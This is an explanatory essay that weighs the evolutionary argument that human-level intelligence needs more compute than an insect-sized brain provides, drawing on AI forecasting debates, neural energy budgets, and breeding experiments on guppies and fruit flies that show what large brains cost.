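# Why evolution produced no insect-sized brain with human-level intelligence, and what that says about the compute intelligence needs

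## The argument and its premises

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from biology that intelligence takes a great deal of computation. Brains use a lot of energy, and the one species that does science and builds machines has a very large brain. No insect comes close to doing either. These writers reason that if intelligence needed little computation, some animal would have evolved it in a smaller brain that used less energy.

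A honeybee has about a million neurons, the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. A human has about 86 billion. Neurons signal to one another across junctions, or synapses, mostly by means of brief electrical pulses, or spikes. The forum essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts the human total at 100 trillion synapses, while Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review on a blog about science and AI, uses a figure ten times higher. The lower total works out at roughly a thousand synapses per neuron, and at that rate a bee would have about a billion. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a bee's neurons drew as much power apiece, its whole brain would need about a quarter of a milliwatt. (The bee's synapses and power are scalings from the human figures, not measurements.)

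An insect-sized brain here means one with roughly ten thousand to one million neurons, regardless of body size. Relative to their bodies, insects have larger brains than any known vertebrate, as *small animals have enormous brains for their size* points out, and mice have about the same brain-to-body ratio as humans. Human-level intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and invent across domains about as well as people do. Some of the writers discussed below use a lower standard.

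Running compute also differs from training compute. Running compute is what a mind or model uses per second while it works, usually measured in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic steps per second. Training compute is the total used to produce a trained model or, by analogy, the total used in a lifetime's learning. The evolutionary-cost argument is mainly about running compute. It is meant to establish a lower bound, an amount below which the task cannot be done, rather than an upper bound, an amount known to be enough.

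### The five premises

The argument usually appears as a remark of a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Neural tissue is costly. An animal with more of it has to find more food.
2. Natural selection removes costs that bring no benefit.
3. Cheap intelligence would have paid. In at least some small-brained lineages, human-level intelligence at an insect's running cost would have meant more surviving offspring.
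4. Evolution could have reached a cheaper design, if one exists, by the small inherited changes open to it and in the time it had.
5. Brain size tracks computation. A brain with few neurons and synapses computes little per second, and a brain with many computes a lot.

The conclusion is that human-level intelligence probably needs far more running compute than an insect-sized brain supplies.

The first four premises are about brain tissue. If they hold, an intelligent animal with a tiny brain should have evolved somewhere, and its absence is a reason to doubt that such a brain is possible. The fifth premise connects that doubt to a claim about how much compute intelligence needs. None of the five is a law of nature, so someone who half believes each of them should be only mildly persuaded by the argument.

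Premise 2 supports only a claim about small changes in the number of neurons. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a careful form of it: neurons use energy, and adding a few is the sort of gradual change that evolution explores well, so most animals should be at the point where a few more neurons would still improve their thinking, but not enough to make up for the extra energy used. An animal could have exactly the right number of neurons for the design it inherited even if a very different design, which evolution could not reach, needed only a hundredth as many. Only premise 4 excludes that possibility. Critics of the argument reply that natural selection is a poor optimizer because it is a local search, meaning that it improves what already exists by small changes, each of which must survive on its own merits.

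Premise 3 depends on how much an animal could gain from intelligence. In a published exchange between Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI, Shulman starts from human jobs. Scores on intelligence tests reportedly correlate with job success at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but only about 0.2 for simple repetitive labour. If the figure is 0.1 or 0.05 for an elephant or an orca, which is less able to handle objects, then the return to intelligence, measured in offspring, is four to ten times lower than for humans. But elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people, and orcas 60 times, so they can feed a large brain much more easily, though the advantage is somewhat smaller than the weights suggest because energy use rises more slowly than body mass. Shulman grants that explanations along these lines are "not fully satisfying".

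A bee might benefit even less from intelligence than an elephant would. But premise 3 supposes that the intelligence would need no more energy than the bee's brain already uses, so a small benefit would be enough for evolution to favor it. A bigger problem is that nobody knows in general what makes intelligence advantageous. The social brain hypothesis ties large brains to the demands of group life, such as tricking rivals and keeping track of companions. According to a letter in Inference, the hypothesis began with a correlation between brain size and group size in primates, which then failed to hold in other animals. In birds, brain size correlated with parenting and pair-bonding instead.

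Premise 5 has a problem too, because brains do a lot besides think. *Are big brains for processing sensory input?*, another forum essay, starts from premises 1 and 2 but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that a blue whale's brain is huge and uses a lot of energy, so it must be doing something useful. The whale seems to need neither great intelligence nor fine control of its limbs, so the extra tissue probably processes sensory input. If much of the human brain does the same, thinking alone may need much less compute than the whole brain performs. The essay's evidence is thin, and its elephant example confused the cerebellum with the cerebrum, as the writer conceded in the comments. The objection doesn't depend on that example, though, because a neuron count does not show which neurons intelligence depends on. According to one of those comments, humans have about 70 billion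 neurons in the cerebellum, 15 billion in the telencephalon (which includes the neocortex) and 1 billion in the brainstem. Still, the telencephalon alone has 15,000 times as many neurons as a bee has in total.

Synapse counts may also overstate the compute that intelligence needs. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or one bit per thousand synapses. The essay concludes that a gaming graphics chip could probably run a human-level AI at human speed.

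### Insects that never became intelligent, and ancestors that never shrank

People who use the argument tend to conflate the observation that no insect ever became intelligent with the observation that no human ancestor kept its intelligence while its brain shrank to a small fraction of its size. The two observations depend on different premises.

The insect version of the argument draws on an enormous number of species over hundreds of millions of years. It hardly depends on premise 2, since an insect has no large brain to trim. It depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, that intelligence would have been worth having for some insect and that a path of small improvements led there from an insect's nervous system. If either premise is false, the absence of clever insects is little evidence about how much compute intelligence needs.

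The shrinkage version starts from an animal that is already intelligent, so it doesn't need to ask whether intelligence would be an advantage. It depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. Human ancestors had a brain that used a lot of energy, and a mutation that reduced its energy use without reducing ability should have spread. This reasoning looks sounder, but it supports a narrower conclusion. It concerns one lineage over a short time, and a local search that starts from a human brain would try slightly more efficient human brains, not a million-neuron brain built on another plan. At best it indicates that a brain of roughly the human design could not use much less energy without losing ability.

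Fossils complicate it further. Barras (2024), in *New Scientist*, describes the site of Gona in Ethiopia, where *Homo erectus* made Acheulean stone tools, including teardrop-shaped hand axes, about 1.6 million years ago. Experiments suggest that these tools are so hard to make that teaching the skill would have required at least rudimentary language. Yet at least some of the individuals at Gona had brains less than half the size of a modern person's, so a brain that small could apparently support both toolmaking and some language. It is less clear how much this weakens the shrinkage version. Making a hand axe takes far less than human-level intelligence, and the brains at Gona had not yet grown to modern size, so they don't show that a brain can shrink and keep its abilities. A factor of two is also very small compared with the factor of 86,000 between a person and a bee.

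### Where the argument appears

Most of the argument's premises were available by the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, observed that the animals whose behaviour suggests near-human intelligence all have nervous systems of about a hundred billion neurons. A million neurons, as in a bee, usually allow behaviour that is fast and interesting but stereotyped. Moravec also credited some birds with intellects comparable to those of the highest mammals, even though flight limits their size, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of a hundred billion neurons.

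Moravec also accepted premises 1 and 2. Partial wiring diagrams of a sea slug and of the locust's flight controller showed neurons in efficient arrangements, which did not surprise him, because needless neurons are a metabolic load and so a disadvantage. But he rejected premise 4. He wrote that physics presumably allows something functionally equivalent to a human being yet "vastly smaller and more efficient", and that evolution on Earth had lacked the time and space to develop it. He therefore never drew the evolutionary-cost argument's conclusion. He used the brain to estimate that the computers of his day fell short by a factor of up to a million.

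*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note on an earlier paper of Moravec's, disputed even that. The note, filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, said there was no guarantee that a billion times more processing power would be enough with the ideas then current. It also said that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if they were programmed well enough.

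Insects come up explicitly in a 2020 online discussion beneath the forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level.) One commenter claimed that the learning algorithm of the human neocortex would work badly in a brain a hundred times smaller. Another remark in the thread gave the evolutionary reason, which was that insects would already have language and composite tools (tools made of several parts) if large brains were not very important for evolving them. This remark covers only language and toolmaking, not the whole of human-level intelligence.

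Shulman's version comes from a dispute over AI forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive from how much computation brains, lifetimes and evolution had used. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay of December 2021. Shulman wrote the top-voted comment on that essay, and Astral Codex Ten reprints its opening under his name. Later in the comment, in a list of what forecasters can learn from hardware, Shulman says that AGI from "smaller-than-insect brains" deserves lower credence than AGI from a mid-range compute budget.

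Shulman gives no derivation. A respondent guessed that his grounds might be that people can already train networks of about insect size and have not got AGI from them, that evolution made insect-sized brains and they were not generally intelligent, or that anything so complex must have some minimum size. Only the second is the evolutionary-cost argument. Shulman's wording is also milder than the 2020 remark, since he favors putting less probability on the bottom of the range without ruling it out. He had studied the subject before, telling Yudkowsky that he had worked on the evolution of brains independently long before, and almost 25 minutes of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are about primate evolution.

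Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, credits Cotra's forecast with predicting the gains from scale and the AI boom, but finds its central date in the 2050s no longer plausible. This is evidence against the timetable, but it doesn't show that an insect's worth of compute would be enough for human-level intelligence, because Cotra assumed requirements many orders of magnitude higher.

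### Three arguments that sound similar

Writers who compare brains with computers often argue that the brain shows some amount of compute to be enough for intelligence. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated the retina's work at 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second. This is an upper bound on the compute needed, and it holds only if engineers find programs as good as the brain's. Yudkowsky, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objects that the brain also uses 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. The evolutionary-cost argument, by contrast, concludes that an amount of compute far below the brain's is not enough.

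Cotra's evolution anchor estimates how much computation evolution used to find intelligence. She multiplied the time for which animals with neurons have existed (about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds) by the number alive at any moment (10<sup>20</sup>) and by the average computation of each (10<sup>5</sup> FLOP/s), and got 10<sup>41</sup> operations. If blind selection found intelligence with that much computation, a search by engineers should need no more, although critics object that the estimate covers only nervous systems and leaves out the animals' environment. The result is an upper bound on something like training compute. It does not show how large the finished brain must be, because the length of a search need not determine the size of the brain it finds.

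A third claim, about hardware, is that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* examines whether intelligence built from neurons has approached a hard limit on processing information. Even if no neuron could send a spike with less energy, the brain might still use far more spikes than its task requires, just as a perfectly efficient chip can run a badly written program. The evolutionary-cost argument depends on the number of operations being hard to reduce, not on neurons being physically perfect. If every neuron wasted nine-tenths of its energy, this would be true of both bees and people, and the difference in size between their brains would still need an explanation.

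## What neural tissue costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. This supports the first premise, that neural tissue needs a lot of energy for its weight. But these percentages don't show how much energy a single neuron uses, or whether that amount is the same in a mouse, a bird and a bee. We would need to know both to work out how much energy an animal would save by thinking with fewer neurons.

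### How a neuron uses energy

The fluid around a neuron is rich in sodium ions, while the inside is rich in potassium ions and has a slightly negative voltage, called the resting potential. Ions constantly leak across the membrane, so the cell has to keep pumping them back. Each pump cycle pushes three sodium ions out, brings two potassium ions in and uses one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose and oxygen. Even a neuron that never sends a signal needs energy for this pumping.

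A spike begins when channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. Potassium then flows out and restores the voltage. As *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* explains, the spike itself uses no ATP, because the energy comes from the difference in ion concentrations, which works like a charged battery. The neuron uses ATP afterwards to pump out the sodium that entered, so a spike that lets in twice as much sodium requires twice as much ATP.

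Synapses also use energy. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the end of the nerve fibre and triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the receiving neuron, sodium flows in there too, and that neuron has to pump it back out. The cells around the synapse must then collect and repackage the glutamate.

### Energy budgets

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy signaling uses in rodents from cell anatomy and the ion flow in each signaling event. They predicted that spikes use 47% of the energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34%, the resting potential 13% and glutamate recycling 3%. Their average neuron, firing four times a second, uses 3.29 billion ATP molecules per second, according to BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*.

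Attwell and Laughlin's share for spikes was too high because they assumed that a spike lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, a figure from the squid's giant nerve fibre. Later recordings from neurons in the mammalian cortex put the amount at only 24% above the minimum. With that correction, *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) assigns 50% to the receiving side of synapses, 21% to spikes and 20% to the resting potential. These shares may change again, since the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that these budgets underestimate the energy used to recycle transmitter packets.

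Only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing, according to Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*. To find where the rest went, they blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the two main parts of the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%, while making proteins took little. Young tissue is still growing, so an adult brain may use less energy on construction.

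In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) worked backwards from the human cortex's known energy supply to the number of spikes it could support. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> ATP molecules a minute. Roughly half of that runs the ion pumps, which use most of their share to maintain resting potentials, leaving 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> molecules a minute for the ions that spikes move. Lennie estimated that each spike uses 2.2 billion ATP molecules. Shared among 19 billion cortical neurons, the supply supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes per second, only about one neuron in 300 can send one at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

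Lennie's estimate of the energy each spike uses is probably too high. Lennie used the old squid assumption, and correcting that alone would raise the average rate the brain's energy supply can sustain to a little over 0.2 spikes per second. Lennie also assumed that human neurons have more synapses than rat neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a more recent comparison of visual cortex, UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*. But even when Lennie chose values that all lowered the energy per spike, the average rate stayed below one spike per second.

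An active task also raises the brain's total energy use only about 5% above its resting level, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025). So an animal can't save much energy by leaving a large brain idle until a hard problem comes along. A mutation that added neurons would have to bring enough benefit to make up for the extra energy those neurons would use even at rest.

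None of these budgets measures how much a brain computes. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimate that computation, roughly a neuron's work in combining its inputs, uses only about 0.1 watts, while communication through spikes and transmitter release uses about 3.5 watts. If that is right, most of the energy spent on signalling goes to moving information around, and a compact brain with short connections might use a good deal less energy without computing any less.

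### The cost per neuron in mammals and birds

Biologists used to assume that larger brains have larger neurons that each need more energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) tested this by dividing published measurements of the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons, for the three rodent and three primate species with data on both. The table gives glucose use per neuron in femtomoles per minute (one femtomole is about 600 million molecules).

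| Species | Neurons in the brain | Glucose per neuron (femtomoles per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 5.20 |
| Rat | 200 million | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 6.00 |
| Human | 86 billion | 5.44 |

The number of neurons varies about 1,200-fold between brains, but the energy used per neuron varies only 1.4-fold, with no trend from small brains to large ones. By these figures, human neurons use an ordinary amount of energy, and the human brain takes a fifth of the body's energy because it has so many of them. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the brain's energy use, whereas doubling an animal's weight raises its total energy use by only about 70%.

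Lennie estimated that a spike in human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in rat cortex. This is compatible with constant energy use per neuron if human neurons fire less often, as Lennie concluded. The constant figure is also an average over very different cells. Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. Within the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues estimated that each large Purkinje cell uses about 60 times as much energy on signalling as each tiny granule cell. The average is steady because mammals keep a fairly constant ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons. Energy use per synapse varies more, and *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* suggests that it could be five or six times lower in large primate brains than in those of rats and cats.

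Six species from two orders is a small sample. Still, if mammals could easily have evolved neurons that use less energy, some of these lineages should have done so. Their similar energy use per neuron is therefore modest evidence that reducing it was hard for mammals.

Neurons in awake pigeons each use an estimated 1.86 femtomoles of glucose per minute, about a third of the mammalian average, according to Neuroscience News' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons*. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues injected the birds with a radioactive form of glucose and followed it through the brain with a scanner. They measured glucose use per gram of tissue and took the number of neurons per gram from a 2016 paper, according to Scientific American, so an error in that count would also make the per-neuron estimate wrong.

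The researchers expected bird neurons to use somewhat less energy than mammalian neurons because they are smaller. But in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), team leader Onur Güntürkün says the difference is too large for size alone to explain. Birds' higher body temperature may contribute, and the remaining causes are unknown. The researchers also suggest that bird neurons process information just as well, but they measured only glucose consumption.

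The pigeon shows that evolution did not minimize the energy that neurons use in mammals. Mammalian neurons, including those of humans, use at least three times the lowest possible amount, although every mammal would have benefited from a brain that used less. Perhaps whatever lets pigeon neurons use less energy doesn't work in a mammal's brain, or perhaps mammals couldn't have evolved it through a series of small changes.

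### The daily bill

Herculano-Houzel's average over the six mammals is 5.79 femtomoles of glucose per neuron per minute. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons use 0.72 moles of glucose a day. That much glucose weighs 129 grams and, at 4 kilocalories (kcal) per gram, provides 516 kcal. One million neurons use 1.5 milligrams a day, or 0.006 kcal.

| Neurons | kcal per day at the mammalian rate | kcal per day at the pigeon's rate |
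|---|---|---|
| 86 billion | 516 | 166 |
| 1 million | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The human figure equals about 25 watts, a little above the usual estimate of 20, partly because the six-species average is slightly above the human value. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives a separate figure for the energy use of one human neuron, which works out to about 410 kcal a day for the whole brain, or 20 watts.

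A person who could think equally well with a million neurons would save 400 to 500 kcal a day, around a fifth of what an adult eats. That is the largest energy saving that natural selection could have favored in a more efficient brain. A human brain that kept all its neurons but used energy at the pigeon's rate per neuron would have saved about 350 kcal a day.

### Insect neurons

The figure of 0.006 kcal assumes that an insect's neurons use as much energy as a mammal's, which may not be true. Insects are mostly cold-blooded and many of their neurons are very small, which should lower their energy use, but cells that have to react quickly use more energy. The human brain would still use 8,600 times as much energy as a bee's if each of the bee's neurons used ten times as much as a mammal's, and 860,000 times as much if each used a tenth.

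Flies provide some of the best measurements of how much information an insect neuron transmits for the energy it uses, because researchers can record from the light-sensitive cells of the eye and calculate how many bits they transmit. Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), in *The metabolic cost of neural information*, estimated that a blowfly uses about 10,000 ATP molecules to send one bit across a single synapse, and one to ten million to transmit a bit in the light-sensitive cell itself or in the neuron it signals to. Later writers sometimes confuse these figures. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the energy per bit as 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> joules "or equivalently" 10,000 ATP molecules, but that much energy corresponds to roughly 600,000 molecules.

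The price also rises with performance. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly photoreceptors demonstrate energy-information trade-offs in neural coding*, compared the same type of cell in four species of fly. The best rates ranged from about 200 bits per second in a fruit fly to about 1,000 in a large flesh fly, and the faster cells used more energy for each bit. (Within any one cell, a bit gets cheaper in brighter light, because keeping up the resting potential costs the same however much the cell transmits.)

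Part of the reason is noise. A cell's voltage is the sum of many small random events, such as single channels opening. Using twice as many events takes about twice the energy but adds at most half a bit to each independent reading of the voltage, because information grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Responding quickly also takes more energy, because a membrane has to let more ions through to follow rapid changes, and the pumps have to send them all back, even in the dark.

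These cells mostly pass signals on, so they are little guide to how much energy reasoning requires. But they are evidence against building a small intelligent brain by sending all of a human brain's signals through a million very busy neurons, because each bit would then take more energy than it does now. A small intelligent brain could run on a bee's energy only if its design needed far less signalling in total.

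### Children, mothers and famine

Adult figures understate the energy a large brain needs, because the brain takes a much larger share of a child's energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) collected estimates of the brain's share of the resting metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per unit of time at rest. The brain uses 3–4% of it in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 20–25% in adult humans. It uses 44% in a five-year-old child and 87% in a newborn. The newborn figure is uncertain, since it comes from older work and Quanta Magazine puts infants closer to 50%. Even with the lower figure, a young child's brain takes about twice the share that an adult's does.

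A child whose brain uses that much energy has less left for growing. Human children grow slowly compared with chimpanzees, and some researchers think selection slowed their bodies' growth to help free up energy for the brain. The brain reaches its final size mainly by growing for longer. The burden also falls on mothers, who have to find better food, eat for more hours a day or nurse for longer. Birth is also harder and more dangerous, because a human baby's head only just fits through the mother's pelvis.

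The need to grow brain tissue doesn't explain the whole of human childhood, though. Judaš and colleagues cite work arguing that childhood and adolescence evolved chiefly because they let mothers have more surviving children, with extra time for brain growth and learning as a secondary benefit. And to the extent that a long childhood provides time for learning, a smaller brain might need that time just as much.

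A large brain is more dangerous to an animal when food is short. The animal can move less and live off its fat, but it can't reduce its brain's energy use very far. Even anaesthesia deep enough to cause unconsciousness lowers that use by only about 45%, which Herculano-Houzel takes as a sign that a waking brain runs close to the limit of its supply. A drop in supply causes blackened vision and then fainting.

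Orangutans feed for four to five hours a day and still lose weight in months when fruit is scarce. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a female then takes in at most about 1,800 kcal a day, of which her brain needs 180. Doubling the neurons of an ancestor with a brain that size would have required another 180 kcal a day, even in months when the animal was already eating too little.

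## Whether selection removes costly brain tissue

Premise 2 of the evolutionary-cost argument is that natural selection removes burdens that bring no benefit. For this to apply to brains, individuals must differ in brain size in ways their offspring inherit, because selection can only act on inherited differences. Extra brain tissue must also reduce the number of surviving offspring unless it helps the animal enough to make up for that. Breeding experiments can test both conditions.

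### Guppies bred for larger and smaller brains

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden bred guppies into large-brained and small-brained lines, using a method described in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* (Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues, 2015). They could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then chose among the offspring according to the parents' brains. They started with three stocks of 75 pairs. They founded two lines from each stock, one from the offspring of the parents with the largest brains for their body length and the other from the offspring of the parents with the smallest, and repeated the selection in each generation.

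After two generations of selection, the large-brained guppy lines had brains 9% larger than the small-brained lines, with no difference in adult body size. The gap reached up to 14% in the third generation. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that by the fifth generation the gap was 15.4% and the number of neurons differed by 11.9%. Bigger cells alone therefore don't explain the larger brains. These results show that guppies inherit differences in brain size and that selection can act on them quickly.

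Scientific American's *Small Guts May Be a Tradeoff for Big Brains* reports that guts were 20% smaller in large-brained male guppies and 8% smaller in large-brained females, and that the large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring. If extra brain tissue reduced wild guppies' offspring by even a tenth as much, selection would soon remove any tissue that did nothing useful. The brain's extra energy use probably doesn't explain the whole loss. A brain that is 9% larger should use about 9% more energy, but that is a much smaller share of what the whole fish uses, and it seems too little to reduce its offspring by a fifth. Breeding for larger brains also selects for the other effects of the same genes, which could explain some of the loss.

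The 2015 follow-up examined how guppies with bigger brains and smaller guts meet their energy needs. Large-brained guppies did not eat detectably more than small-brained ones or digest their food any better, though the digestion test used only twelve pooled samples of droppings and could have missed a modest difference. Large-brained females, but not males, grew more slowly in their first ten weeks, and the difference in size had disappeared by the age of two years. Some of the energy for the larger brain therefore came from slower growth, as it does in human children.

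It is less clear whether the larger brains made the guppies cleverer. In the original experiment, large-brained females did much better at a task that required a rudimentary sense of number, while males seemed to gain nothing. The biologists Healy and Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended the result in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Males did benefit in a later test with a different reward. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when researchers gave 96 females from the seventh generation a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict their learning strategies.

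In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist who studies how much energy brains use, said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

### What learning costs a fruit fly

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for better learning, then looked for harmful side effects. They let the flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine, and later offered both flavours again without the quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter, because the flies that chose it tended to be those that remembered. The flies' learning improved, but in 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae from the improved lines competed less well when food was short. Larvae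 don't lay eggs, so inheriting the ability left them worse off before they could use it for the task it was selected on.

Forming long-term memories can also make flies die sooner when they have no food or water. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate a smell with a shock. Flies that rest between training sessions form long-term memories, which require new proteins. Flies trained without rests form a less stable kind of memory that needs no new protein. Mery and Kawecki then took away all food and water. The flies with new long-term memories died about four hours, or 19%, sooner than untrained flies, according to a news report by Fagan (2005). The flies with the less stable memories survived as long as the untrained ones.

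In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, Plaçais and Preat starved flies for 21 hours before the same kind of training and found that they formed only a type of memory that takes less energy than long-term memory. This switch depends on two pairs of dopamine-releasing neurons. They normally fire in pulses during the rests between training sessions, but they are nearly silent in starved flies. When the researchers forced these neurons to fire, starved flies formed long-term memories but survived for about 30% less time. Firing the neurons without training didn't shorten the flies' lives, so the harm came from forming the memories. Starved flies still form long-term memories of smells that lead to sugar, presumably because the sugar provides more energy than forming the memory uses.

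Flies can also lose learning ability over many generations. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that populations that had adapted to poor food learned less well. There also seems to be a trade-off between long life and learning. In *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008), long-lived flies showed almost 40% less learning ability early in life.

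The result closest to premise 2 comes from an experiment on mating. Male fruit flies usually fight off rivals and choose among females. Kawecki and Brian Hollis forced males into monogamy, which removed one use for learning. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning, The New York Times (2014) reported. The ability might have declined even if it put the flies at no disadvantage, because harmful mutations build up in anything an animal no longer needs, but a few dozen generations is a short time for that.

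All of these are drawbacks of learning, and it isn't obvious how much they depend on the amount of brain tissue. A fly can save energy by forming fewer lasting memories while keeping all its neurons.

### How animals pay for large brains

Humans and chimpanzees have similar basal metabolic rates for their weight, although the human brain is about three times as large, so some other part of the human body must use less energy. *The expensive-tissue hypothesis* (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) proposed that this part was the gut. The gut and liver take as much energy to run as the brain, and humans have a smaller gut than expected for a primate of their size. A small gut can support a large brain only if the food is rich, so the hypothesis also involves a shift toward meat and other foods that are easier to digest. In a later lecture, *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello called the change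 of diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth and said it need not have been a "prime mover", meaning that better food made a larger brain possible but may not have been the reason it evolved.

The proposed trade between gut and brain did not hold up across mammals. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler compared brain size with the weights of other organs in 100 species, including 23 primates, in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011). They excluded fat from body weight because it would make a fat animal's brain seem small for its size. Species with larger brains did not have smaller guts or other costly organs, but they did have less fat. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that body fat and a large brain are two ways of surviving a food shortage, since an animal can live off its reserves or be clever enough to find food. Humans have both, perhaps because carrying fat hampers a walking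 animal less than a climbing one.

The broader expensive-brain hypothesis has largely replaced the original. According to *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, a lineage can support a larger brain by using less energy elsewhere, such as in the gut, or by taking in more energy overall. It can also save energy on growth, movement and reproduction. National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* says human ancestors may have saved energy by growing slowly and by walking on two legs, which takes less energy than knuckle-walking or climbing.

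This version is harder to refute, because almost any energy saving elsewhere in the body can count as support for it. Comparisons within and between species have given mixed results. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* (Huang, Yu and Liao, 2018) lists wood frogs and guppies as animals in which larger brains go with smaller guts, but cites several other studies that found no such trade-off. *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) reports dissections of 60 pipefish, relatives of the seahorse, in which females with larger brains had less fat. But the study compared brain size with half a dozen tissues in three groups of fish, and this was the only clear negative correlation, so it could be chance. Individuals in good condition can also grow more of every tissue, which hides any trade-off that exists.

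Some of the clearest evidence that large brains need more energy comes from African fish that find prey with weak electric fields. Washington University in St. Louis' *Why big brains are rare* describes a study of 30 species of these fish, one of which has a brain that makes up 3% of its body weight, a slightly larger share than in humans. The species with the largest brains needed the most oxygen, and those with the smallest needed the least. Bruce Carlson, whose laboratory did the work, suggests that an animal can support a moderately larger brain by using less energy elsewhere, but that a very large one requires more food. That would help explain the mixed results, since the differences in brain size among guppies and among frogs are only moderate. The need for oxygen may also confine the largest-brained species to fast rivers, where it is plentiful, while their smaller-brained relatives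 can live in swamps too.

Premise 2 doesn't depend much on which organ gives up energy for the brain. If an animal has to eat more, grow more slowly or live in fewer places to support its brain, then brain tissue that does nothing for it is a disadvantage. This is true even though the gut hypothesis failed.

The rest of the argument depends more on what limits brain size. Isler and van Schaik, in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, suggest that if cleverness is useful in many ways to nearly every primate, most of the differences in primate brain size may come from how well each species can avoid the burdens of a large brain. *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring*, from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, makes a similar case across vertebrates: the largest brains for a given body size belong to lineages that keep their bodies warm and have large young. If these burdens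 hold most animals back, a mutation that gave the same ability for less energy should have spread almost anywhere it arose. This would strengthen premise 3, that selection would have favored intelligence that used less energy. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about premise 4, whether evolution could reach a more efficient design.

### Animals that cut back

Common shrews shrink their brains for the winter. An individual shrew's braincase loses about 15% of its size between summer and the coldest months, then partly grows back in spring. Shrews don't hibernate and can't store much fat, so a smaller brain presumably helps them survive when prey is scarce. But the regrown tissue must be useful, or shrews would do better to keep small brains all year. The winter shrinkage is therefore slightly different from the loss of useless tissue, because the shrew temporarily gives up useful tissue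 that needs too much energy to maintain.

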